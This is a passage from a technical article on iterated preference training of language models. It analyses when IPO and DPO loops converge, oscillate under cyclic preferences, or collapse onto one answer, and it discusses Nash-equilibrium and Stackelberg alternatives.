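With only two answers, the choice of $\mu$ makes no difference, because the gap between their win rates is always $P_{12}-\tfrac12$. With three, it can change which answer ranks first. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If nearly all the sampled answers are C, B has a win rate of about 0.99 and A only about 0.51. At $\tau=1$ with an even reference, IPO then makes B about 1.6 times as probable as A, although A beats B. If nearly all the sampled answers are A, then A ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed $\mu$ avoids this problem for every preference matrix. If preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that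 there is one consistent ranking and the margin never shrinks as answers get further apart in it, sampling changes the sizes of the gaps but not the ranking.

### From one policy to the next

In the loop, the reference follows the latest policy to a degree $\alpha$, and a share $\lambda$ of the sampled answers comes from it. Substituting both into the solution gives the update

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}P\big(\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0\big)\right).$$

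For $\alpha<1$, taking logarithms and collecting terms shows that a stable policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\log\pi^*_i = \log\pi_{\text{ref},i} + \frac{(P\mu^*)_i}{\tau(1-\alpha)} + \text{constant},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the sampling distribution that $\pi^*$ produces. A loop with a fixed reference and KL coefficient $\tau(1-\alpha)$ has the same stable policy. Setting $\alpha=0.9$ therefore weakens the penalty tenfold in the long run.

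There is always exactly one stable policy when $\alpha<1$, whatever $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are. The update is continuous and keeps the log probabilities within fixed bounds, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one. If $\pi'$ were another, subtracting the two equations would give

$$\log\pi^*-\log\pi' = \frac{\lambda}{\tau(1-\alpha)}\left(P-\tfrac12\right)(\pi^*-\pi') + \text{constant},$$

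where $P-\tfrac12$ means subtracting one half from every entry. Now multiply each side, entry by entry, by $\pi^*-\pi'$ and add up. The right side comes to zero, because entries $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ of $P-\tfrac12$ cancel. The left side is positive unless the two policies are the same.

So this loop has only one stable policy, and an early lead can't lock in a bad answer as it can in Wei and colleagues' model of drifting tastes. If the loop fails to settle, it is because its rounds keep missing that policy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) asks whether strong feedback makes stable models hard to find by any method, or only by plain retraining. In this loop, the difficulty comes from plain retraining. Near the stable policy, the feedback through $P-\tfrac12$ acts as a rotation, and small enough partial steps in log probability always spiral inward.

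Continuity matters here because there might be no stable policy without it. If developers sampled only the policy's most probable answer, the data would change abruptly whenever a different answer became the most probable.

### The loop as performative prediction

At $\alpha=0$ the loop is repeated risk minimization. Take the data point to be an opponent $j$, drawn from $\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$, and let the loss be

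$$\ell(j;\pi) = \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}.$$

When $\alpha = 0$, the loss stays the same from round to round and only the opponents change. When $\alpha > 0$, the reference also changes, so the loss depends on the previous policy and the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not apply directly.

| Performative prediction | IPO loop at $\alpha=0$ |
|---|---|
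| Sensitivity of the data, $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ |
| Effect of the data on the gradient, $L$ | $\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert_2$ |
| Curvature of the loss, $\gamma$ | $2\tau$ |

Changing the policy changes the mix of opponents by $\lambda$ times as much. This changes the win rates and therefore the gradient. The spectral norm $\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert_2$, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, bounds the change in the gradient. The average win rate is linear in $\pi$, so all the curvature comes from the KL penalty. The KL divergence has a second derivative of at least 2 in directions that keep the total probability at one. The ratio $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is therefore $\lambda\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert_2/(2\tau)$.

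Performative optimality is not a useful goal under this loss. At $\lambda=1$, each policy is compared with itself, so its average win rate is always one half and only the penalty varies. The untrained reference minimizes the penalty, so it is the optimal policy.

### The convergence theorem

Chen and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\left\lVert P-\tfrac12\right\rVert_2 < 1,$$

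the loop has one fixed point and reaches it from every start that gives each answer some probability. At $\alpha=0$ this is the condition $\varepsilon L/\gamma<1$ with the values in the table.

The proof tracks $x$, the list of the current policy's log probabilities, centered so that they average zero. One round multiplies $x$ by $\alpha$, adds $\lambda/\tau$ times the centered vector $(P-\tfrac12)\pi$, and adds a constant. When $x$ changes slightly, $\pi$ changes by at most the size of that change times the largest variance that the entries of a vector of length 1 can have when drawn with probabilities $\pi$. Two entries of such a vector differ by at most $\sqrt2$, so the variance is at most $(\sqrt2)^2/4=\tfrac12$. A round therefore multiplies the distance between two policies, measured in centered log probabilities, by at most $\alpha+\lambda\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert_2/(2\tau)$, and the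 update is a contraction when this factor is below 1.

Developers rarely know $P$, but every entry of $P-\tfrac12$ is at most one half in absolute value, so its norm is at most $(K-1)/2$. The loop therefore converges under any preferences if $\alpha+\lambda(K-1)/(4\tau)<1$. With four answers, a fixed reference and fully on-policy sampling, this condition requires $\tau>0.75$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual KL coefficient much lower, at 0.01 to 0.1. At $\tau=0.1$, the theorem covers a fixed-reference, on-policy loop only if the norm is below 0.2. For two answers, that means people prefer the better one less than 70% of the time.

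Loops can settle far outside this range. With two answers and a fixed reference, a loop settles after one round whatever the preferences, because sampling doesn't affect the result. A less trivial example has three answers with Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, an even fixed reference, $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.1$. The norm is 0.50, so the left side of the condition is 2.5, but the best answer's probability still goes from 33% to 87.2%, then to 89.2%, and stays there.

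The condition is too strict for two reasons. The variance reaches one half only when the policy splits evenly between two answers, and it is much smaller when one answer dominates. The norm also assumes that the policy always moves in the direction in which feedback is strongest. Chen and colleagues describe the norm as measuring the part of $P$ that can cause cycling, but it really measures how strong the preferences are. The consistent ranking above has a norm of 0.50, while a cycle in which each answer beats the next 73% of the time has a norm of only 0.40. (For such a cycle with an even fixed reference, the loop becomes unstable at 1.5 times the guaranteed value of $\lambda/\tau$, so there the condition is fairly close.)

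### Resetting the reference every round

At $\alpha=1$ the condition fails for every $\tau$ and every $\lambda$. This alone doesn't prove that a loop with a reset reference is unstable. But the terms in $\log \pi^*$ cancel in the fixed-point equation, leaving the requirement that all answers have the same win rate. If one answer beats every other, no policy that gives all answers some probability can meet this requirement. The KL coefficient also drops out, so a larger $\tau$ makes the policy change more slowly but doesn't alter its possible fixed points. Chen and colleagues show separately that such a loop collapses under strictly ranked, strongly transitive preferences, and that it can't settle on the even split in a symmetric cycle.

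Researchers disagree about whether to reset the reference model each round. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that, for a reward model $r$, $N$ rounds with resets give $\pi_N \propto \pi_0\exp(N r/\tau)$. As $N$ grows, the policy ends up giving only the highest-reward answer, so they advise keeping on-policy DPO anchored to the original model. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, reset the reference every round in their standard online algorithm. They argue that updating both the reference and the data can let the model produce good answers that the original model rarely or never gives.

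The difference is modest over a few rounds but becomes serious when the number of rounds is not set in advance. For training on reward scores, Kim, Yun and colleagues also propose a compromise: reset the reference but subtract $\tau\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$, the part of the reward that the policy has already learned. Subtracting the full amount gives the same result as a fixed reference when the policy can fit the rewards exactly.

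### Why DPO can ignore where its pairs come from

DPO has no closed-form solution for general preferences. Chen and colleagues characterize its optimum by a condition on the fitted scores $\theta_i$, defined as before:

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij} = \sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

The left side is answer $i$'s actual win rate, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted scores imply. DPO matches these averages, but not necessarily every pair.

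Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with $P_{ij}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$. Setting $\theta=r$ matches every pair, so it matches the averages under any $\mu$. If $\mu$ gives every answer some probability, the loss is strictly convex up to a constant added to all scores, so the solution is unique up to that constant. DPO then returns $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\tau)$ for every such $\mu$.

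With a fixed reference, the loop therefore finishes in one round. The policy still changes its own training data as much as before, but the same policy fits all of these datasets best, so model-dependent sampling by itself does no harm here. If the reference partly follows the policy, the gap in log probability to the stable policy shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ per round. With full resets, the policy still concentrates on the best answer, because the reference causes that problem.

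IPO doesn't have this property, even under exact Bradley–Terry preferences. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gap in win rate between the top two answers is 0.15 when nearly all opponents are the worst answer, and 0.23 when nearly all are the best.

### What breaks the invariance

Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every full-coverage $\mu$ only if preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry. If nearly all the samples are two answers, $i$ and $j$, DPO has to match $P_{ij}$, so one set of scores can be optimal under every $\mu$ only if it matches every pair. No set of scores can do this in the example where A narrowly beats both B and C but B beats C 99% of the time. When the opponents are nearly all C, DPO makes B 95 times as probable as A at $\tau=1$, compared with 1.6 times for IPO. This error remains even with unlimited comparisons.

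Once preferences depart from Bradley–Terry, DPO needs its own stability condition, and the one that Chen and colleagues prove is

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{\tau\,\mu_{\min}^2\,s}<1.$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest probability in $\pi_0$, and $s$, which is at most one quarter, is the slope of $\sigma$ at the widest gap between fitted scores. With four answers, an even $\pi_0$, half the samples on-policy and a fixed reference, DPO's condition cannot hold unless $\tau>128$, while IPO's requires only $\tau>0.375$. At $\lambda=1$, DPO has no guarantee. Much of this difference must come from the proof, since a DPO loop with a fixed reference and exact Bradley–Terry preferences settles at any $\tau$. But some of it reflects a real difference between the methods, because when preferences are close to even, DPO's fitted scores are about four times IPO's and respond about four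 times as strongly to a change in sampling.

Missing coverage is a separate problem even if preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry, as in the three-answer case of Azar and colleagues. Kim, Bai and colleagues show that a small gradient step raises an answer's probability if that answer wins more often than the current policy implies, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. In their analysis, an answer that never appears in a pair gets no update, so a good answer that the policy has wrongly dropped may never return under fully on-policy sampling.

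A finite dataset often misses rare answers. An answer with a probability of 0.1% is absent from 100 on-policy pairs about 82% of the time, and few developers collect 100 pairs for one prompt. Drawing some samples from a broad fixed source keeps such answers in the comparisons.

### How fast online DPO converges

On-policy sampling can also speed up learning. Kim, Yun and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO with a fixed reference and exact Bradley–Terry preferences. In their model, an answer's log probability is the reference's plus a weighted sum of known features, and the target policy has the same form. The first batch must be large enough for the starting policy's answers to provide some information about the target. The updated policy is then closer to the target, so its answers are more informative, and the next update is more accurate. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round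 until it reaches a floor set by sampling noise.

On-policy DPO can need far fewer comparisons than DPO on a fixed dataset. Suppose the starting policy covers the target so poorly that learning anything takes 10,000 comparisons, the two policies are at most 5 units apart in parameter space, and the goal is an error of 0.1. Without constants and logarithmic corrections, the formulas of Kim, Yun and colleagues give about a million comparisons for DPO on a fixed dataset and 39,000 for on-policy DPO. They also design a sampler that draws half its answers from the latest policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to cover all the features. This sampler needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons it requires doesn't depend on how well the starting policy covers the target.

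Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study single gradient steps instead of full rounds. They assume exact gradients, a separate parameter for each answer, and scores between 0 and 1. If both answers come from a uniform distribution, the error in any score difference after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. With a mixed sampler that depends on the current policy, the bound is $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five steps, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002.

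The mixed sampler corrects an imbalance in DPO's gradient, which responds weakly to errors on lopsided pairs because $\sigma$ is flat there. It samples some pairs uniformly. For the others, it draws one answer from a distribution tilted toward what training has favored so far and the other from a distribution tilted the opposite way, so lopsided pairs appear more often. With the right step size, only second-order errors remain.

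The speed advantage is smaller when gradients are noisy, and Shi and colleagues prove only that the mixed sampler's error falls to a small multiple of the noise. They also tested a practical version on language models for three rounds. On test prompts from a safety dataset, its answers won 80.7% of comparisons with the original model's answers, versus 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 73.3% for ordinary DPO. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so these figures measure how well each method optimized that reward, which may differ from what people want.

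### What the model leaves out

Chen and colleagues test their theorems by iterating the update on four-answer preference matrices built from human ratings, without training a language model. Their loop simplifies a real training loop in four ways.

- There is only one prompt. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one changes its answers to others.
- The list of answers is finite and fixed. Real answers are sequences of tokens, and their number makes the general bound $(K-1)/2$ useless. The norm of $P-\tfrac12$ may still be moderate if most pairs of answers are close to ties.
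- Each round finds the exact optimum over all possible policies. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, and similar answers move together.
- $P$ is known exactly. A real judge supplies a limited number of noisy choices.

The assumption of exact optimization leaves out effects that can reverse the intended change. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO step can lower the probability of both the winner and the loser if the two affect the model's weights in similar ways. The step widens the margin between them, but the lost probability goes to other answers. In one test, the researchers asked a model with half a billion parameters for 11 × 12 and trained it to prefer five correct answers over five incorrect ones. The correct answers became more probable, but so did the model's original top answer, which belonged to neither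 group. In Chen and colleagues' model, an exact round would have adjusted that answer's probability according to its own win rate.

Chen and colleagues added noise by replacing each entry of $P$ with the average of five simulated comparisons, and still saw loops settle, oscillate and collapse. But they drew these comparisons once per run and reused them for all 3,000 rounds. In a real loop, each round introduces new errors, and the next policy inherits part of them, as in the variance rule of Gao and colleagues.

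## Oscillation when preferences form a cycle

In a preference cycle, people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When the policy favors A, answer C wins most of its comparisons, so the next round favors C. The round after that favors B, because B beats C, and the following round favors A again, because A beats B. The policy can repeat this cycle forever even if people's preferences never change.

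### Where cycles come from

A population's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. One third of people rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows that these three rankings produce a cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the population.

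A three-way cycle that comes from pooling consistent rankings can't be very strong, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three links. The three winning percentages therefore add up to at most 200%, and if they are equal, each is at most two thirds. Stronger cycles need another source, such as a judge who compares different pairs on different grounds. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes test data built this way from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Comparing each pair on a different quality gave sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model may also draw on several consistent rankings when asked repeatedly, and that pooling its choices produces the cycle.

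### How common cycles are

Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings over three answers are cyclic. If at least three people rank the answers independently and at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This also holds if some answers tend to rank higher, as long as their advantage stays within fixed bounds. Real lists often contain answers that almost everyone rejects, so cycles are probably less likely in practice than under these assumptions. A cycle also matters less when it doesn't include the top answer, as in Liu and colleagues' example where three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them.

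Researchers have measured cycles in language models that act as judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found inconsistent triples on 4% to 8% of prompts for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Choosing at random within each pair would give 25%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from chance. Part of the inconsistency came from position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. These judges are all older models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

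GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models that wrote the answers were close in quality. That is a bad sign for on-policy training, where a single model writes all the answers. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the models when they averaged over prompts, but a training loop compares answers to one prompt at a time.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, when measures such as accuracy, speed and output length are treated as votes on which model is better. This is weak evidence about preferences between answers, because the votes compare whole models and a subject counted as cyclic if any three measures produced a cycle.

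### The update near the even split

Chen and colleagues analyze a symmetric cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$:

$$P-\tfrac12=\begin{pmatrix}0&a&-a\\-a&0&a\\a&-a&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The base reference and the fixed sampling source both give each answer a probability of one third. The stable policy does too, because every answer then wins half its comparisons. To see whether the loop returns to this policy after a small disturbance, we write $\pi_t=\tfrac13+\delta_t$ and follow $\delta_t$ through one round.

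1. A small change $\delta_t$ in the probabilities changes their logarithms by $3\delta_t$. The reference passes on a share $\alpha$ of this, or $3\alpha\delta_t$.
2. The win rates change by $\lambda(P-\tfrac12)\delta_t$, which adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{\tau}(P-\tfrac12)\delta_t$ to the log probabilities.
3. Converting back to probabilities divides both terms by 3.

The result is

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx\alpha\,\delta_t+\frac{\lambda}{3\tau}\left(P-\tfrac12\right)\delta_t.$$

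The matrix $P-\tfrac12$ rotates any such displacement by a quarter turn and multiplies its length by $a\sqrt3$. The eigenvalues of the update are therefore

$$\alpha\pm i\,\frac{a\lambda}{\tau\sqrt3}.$$

The part that the reference preserves and the part that the comparisons add are at right angles, so Pythagoras gives the new length. The displacement grows if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1.$$

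This calculation covers only policies close to the even split. But for $\alpha<1$, the loop has no other stable policy, and no other policy lands exactly on the even split after a round. The fixed part of the reference keeps the log probabilities bounded. So when the condition holds, the policy keeps moving forever from every start except the even split.

### Thresholds for a strong cycle

Suppose $a=0.3$, so that each answer beats the next 80% of the time, and all answers come from the latest model ($\lambda=1$). The contraction theorem guarantees convergence for weak updates, and the eigenvalues show instability for strong ones.

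| Reference tracking | Loop must settle | Even split is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ | $1/\tau<3.85$ ($\tau>0.26$) | $1/\tau>5.77$ ($\tau<0.17$) |
| $\alpha=0.9$ | $1/\tau<0.38$ ($\tau>2.6$) | $1/\tau>2.52$ ($\tau<0.40$) |
| $\alpha=1$ | no guarantee | always |

Between the two thresholds, small disturbances die out, but neither result covers large ones. The gap is wider at $\alpha=0.9$ mainly because the contraction theorem adds $\alpha$ to the feedback as if both pointed in the same direction, which allows feedback of only 0.1. The two are at right angles here, so the actual limit is 0.44.

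When people each have a consistent ranking but their rankings differ, their combined preferences can form a cycle with $a$ at most $1/6$. With a fixed reference and on-policy sampling, the cycle with $a=1/6$ is unstable under IPO when $\tau$ is below 0.096. For DPO, Chen and colleagues derive the instability condition $\alpha^2+16a^2\lambda^2/(3\tau^2)\ge1$, which gives a $\tau$ threshold of 0.38 for the same cycle. At $\tau=0.1$, a symmetric cycle makes the loop oscillate once each answer beats the next more than 54% of the time under DPO, or 67% under IPO.

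If developers reset the reference every round, the swings also grow without limit. The win rates in a symmetric cycle average one half, which adds $1/(2\tau)$ to the average log probability, but rescaling the probabilities always subtracts more than that. The average log probability of the three answers therefore falls every round, and the policy gets closer to dropping some of them. In a real loop with a limited number of samples, an answer could disappear from the comparisons by chance. The cycle would then end, and the policy would move to whichever remaining answer wins.

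### A few rounds by hand

Take the same cycle with $\tau=0.1$, a fixed reference and a policy that starts slightly in favor of A. The new probabilities are proportional to

$$e^{3(\pi_B-\pi_C)},\qquad e^{3(\pi_C-\pi_A)},\qquad e^{3(\pi_A-\pi_B)}.$$

In the first round these weights are 1, 0.74 and 1.35, and dividing by their sum gives 32%, 24% and 44%.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
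| 1 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 32% | 56% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 2% | 86% |
| 6 | 1% | 86% | 14% |
| 7 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| 8 | 15% | 1% | 84% |

The lead passes from A to C to B and back to A. At $\tau=0.2$, between the two thresholds, the swings from the same start shrink by about 13% per round.

A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would miss the oscillation. In the table, the policy after round 5 beats the one after round 4 in 66% of comparisons, and the policies after rounds 6 and 7 each beat their predecessor in 69%. But the policy after round 7 wins only 48% of comparisons against the one after round 4.

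### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues looked for the same behavior in preference matrices built from human ratings. The HelpSteer dataset contains 35,331 answers rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They randomly chose four answers for each prompt that had at least four, which gave 7,497 sets. For every pair in a set, they picked one attribute at random and computed the preference probability as $\sigma(s_i-s_j)$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two answers' scores on that attribute. A difference of one point gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of two points gives 88%.

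This produced 118 cyclic matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and they left out the remaining 2,455. The 1.6% cyclic share doesn't measure how often human preferences form cycles, because the cycles come from switching attributes between pairs.

They then simulated 3,000 rounds of the IPO update on each matrix, starting from equal probabilities and without training any language models. They measured oscillation as how much each answer's probability varied over time after an initial period, averaged over the four answers. On the cyclic matrices, average oscillation was near zero when $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\tau$ were both small and grew as either increased. Results varied widely between matrices. In the DPO version, oscillation grew with $\lambda$ and $1/\tau$ but depended little on $\alpha$.

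One of their illustrative runs doesn't fit the update rule. They describe persistent oscillation at $\alpha=0.9$ and $\lambda/\tau=0.4$, but for the matrix they print, the largest possible growth factor near the stable policy is about 0.91, so small disturbances should die out. Their other oscillating example, at $\alpha=0.45$ and $\lambda/\tau=8$, agrees with the formula.

With sampling noise added to a cyclic matrix, strongly oscillating runs drifted out of step with each other, and averaging them hid much of the movement. Real training might have the same problem. If different prompts are at different points in their cycles, an average over prompts can look steady while the answers to individual prompts keep changing.

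### The loop as a game

The loop can also be described as a game in which two players each submit an answer and the player whose answer the judge prefers wins. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) states this as a constant-sum game with payoff matrix $P$. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent, and the minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. In the symmetric cycle, the equilibrium gives each answer equal probability. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when that answer beats every other. Otherwise, it mixes at least three answers.

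With $\alpha=\lambda=1$, the IPO loop is a standard method for playing such games, called multiplicative weights, with the policy as its own opponent. The policy circles the equilibrium, but its average over time can come close. A standard bound says that no answer beats the average of the first $T$ policies with probability greater than

$$\frac12+\frac{\tau\log K}{T}+\frac{1}{8\tau}.$$

For three answers, $\tau=10$ and 1,000 rounds, this is about 52%. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) describes the same pattern in many standard algorithms, where the average over rounds converges but the last round does not. Developers usually want to deploy the last model. To deploy the average, they would have to store every earlier model and pick one at random for each prompt.

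### Smaller steps toward the same policy

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, looks for the equilibrium directly. The usual version adds a KL penalty for both players:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. This game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the stable policy of the on-policy IPO loop with a fixed reference. Iterated IPO therefore already aims at the right policy but may overshoot it.

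Mirror descent moves toward the same target in smaller steps. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, describe an update with step size $\eta$ whose solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\eta\tau}\,\exp(\eta P\pi_t).$$

This is the IPO loop with $\alpha=1-\eta\tau$ and a KL coefficient of $1/\eta$. For the cycle with $a=0.3$ and a target penalty of $\tau=0.1$, a step size of 10 reproduces the loop in the table above, where a small displacement grows by 73% per round. A step size of 1 corresponds to $\alpha=0.9$ and a KL coefficient of 1, and the displacement shrinks by 8% per round. Raising $\alpha$ alone makes a cycle less stable, but raising the KL coefficient along with it can make the oscillation die out without changing the target.

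Mirror descent converges to the regularized equilibrium if the step sizes follow a suitable schedule. Several training methods approximate mirror descent. The original NLHF method learns a model of preferences and trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) instead fits each mirror-descent step directly to labelled pairs with a squared loss, much as IPO does.

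### Anticipating the opponent's next move

A policy overshoots because it responds to an earlier version of its opponent, which has changed by the next round. An optimistic update extrapolates the latest change in win rates by replacing $P\pi_t$ with $2P\pi_t-P\pi_{t-1}$. An extragradient update takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and uses them to take the real step from the original policy. This requires a second batch of comparisons each round.

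The optimistic and extragradient updates can both work even if developers reset the reference every round. In the symmetric cycle with $a=0.3$ and $\tau=0.5$, a small displacement grows by 6% per round under the plain update, but it eventually shrinks by about 7% per round under the optimistic update and by 5% under the extragradient update.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in the last round, at a linear rate after an initial period, without any KL penalty. Their theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability. This is a demanding assumption for language models, which can always produce answers that lose to everything else. The assumption fails even for the cyclic HelpSteer matrix that illustrates the IPO oscillations, because its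 equilibrium gives the fourth answer zero probability.

Pásztor and colleagues cite EGPO, an extragradient method for preference optimization, as an example of a method with strong last-round guarantees. Many such results assume that the learner sees exact win rates. The guarantees are much weaker when players learn only from the outcomes of their own moves. In the first high-probability result for matrix games, the error after $T$ rounds fell like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it could take 256 times as many rounds.

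### Leaders, followers and gradual training

Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning from human feedback, in which a Leader policy gives an answer and a Follower policy sees it and tries to give a better one. The Leader learns to choose answers that are hard to beat. The Follower learns faster than the Leader, so the Leader faces a more settled opponent than in simultaneous play. If both policies have a positive KL penalty and the Leader's reference policy gives every answer some probability, there is exactly one equilibrium, but this doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

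Suppose 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Without penalties, the Leader picks A, whose lowest win rate is 40%, against C. The Follower replies with C. If the Follower then responds to its own answers, it produces B and then A, so a user would see all three options.

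The Nash equilibrium for the same population gives A a probability of 50%, B 20% and C 30%. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs ranks B first, because B has the best average win rate. If the data leave out comparisons between A and C, it ranks A first. The methods therefore differ in which policy is optimal as well as in how they reach it. Liu and colleagues favor the Nash mixture because it preserves minority preferences, while Pásztor and colleagues argue that random answers can be undesirable where consistency matters.

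In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate preferences into a consistent ranking and a cyclic remainder. Their training starts with the ranking and gradually introduces the cyclic part, which they say stabilizes convergence to the Nash equilibrium. This seems sensible when the ranking is the larger part. In the example above, though, the ranking puts B first, while the equilibrium gives B the lowest probability, so training would start by moving in the wrong direction.

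### Finding the equilibrium from samples

Most convergence results for these methods treat the preference matrix as known, but in real training it must be estimated from comparisons. Nan and colleagues construct a case where INPO rarely samples the answers it needs data on, so the number of samples required grows exponentially in $1/\tau$. At $\tau=0.01$, their bound implies that INPO remains far from equilibrium at least half the time, even with nine billion samples. At $\tau=0.1$, the bound is too weak to rule anything out. It also describes a worst case rather than typical training.

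Their alternative, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy that looks for opponents in poorly sampled parts of the game. They prove that this removes the exponential dependence, assuming that preferences stay fixed throughout training and that the set of possible policies is finite and contains the equilibrium and nearly all the mirror-descent steps leading to it.

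## Concentration on one answer when preferences are consistent

When preferences follow one consistent ranking, they contain no cycle to keep the policy changing, so the loop usually converges. But it may converge to a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time, even if people only slightly prefer that answer to the others.

### Two answers

Suppose people prefer the first of two answers with probability $p$. The log-odds $x_t=\log(\pi_{t,1}/\pi_{t,2})$ describe the policy completely. The gap between the two win rates is $p-\tfrac12$ whatever the sampling distribution, so with an even base reference one round of IPO gives

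$$x_{t+1}=\alpha x_t+\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\tau}.$$

If developers reset the reference every round ($\alpha=1$), the log-odds grow by the same amount each time and never stop. If $\alpha<1$, each round keeps only a share $\alpha$ of what earlier rounds built up, and the log-odds approach

$$x^*=\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\tau(1-\alpha)}.$$

For exact DPO, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ replaces $p-\tfrac12$ in both formulas. The table shows the first answer's probability when 60% of people prefer it and $\tau=0.1$.

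| Round | IPO, $\alpha=0$ | IPO, $\alpha=0.9$ | IPO, $\alpha=1$ | DPO, $\alpha=0$ | DPO, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 73% | 87% | 88% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 73% | 94% | 95% | 98.3% | 99.9995% |
| 4 | 73% | 97% | 98% | 98.3% | 99.99999% |
| Limit | 73% | 99.995% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |

Over four rounds, $\alpha=0.9$ is hard to tell apart from a full reset. Its limit is also so close to 100% that the difference would rarely matter to a user.

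A round of DPO adds more to the log-odds than a round of IPO because DPO converts the win rate into a difference between scores, which has no upper limit, while IPO uses the win rate itself. DPO adds about four times as much near an even split, 5.5 times as much at a win rate of $p=0.9$, and 9.4 times as much at $p=0.99$.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same result for a single round of DPO or RLHF: the policy raises people's preference probabilities to the power $1/\tau$. If 80% of people prefer an answer, the policy gives it 99.9999% of the time at $\tau=0.1$, compared with 95% under IPO. DPO matches the population's split only at $\tau=1$, well above the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1. So a single round can remove most of the variety, and further rounds with resets remove the rest.

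### The collapse theorem

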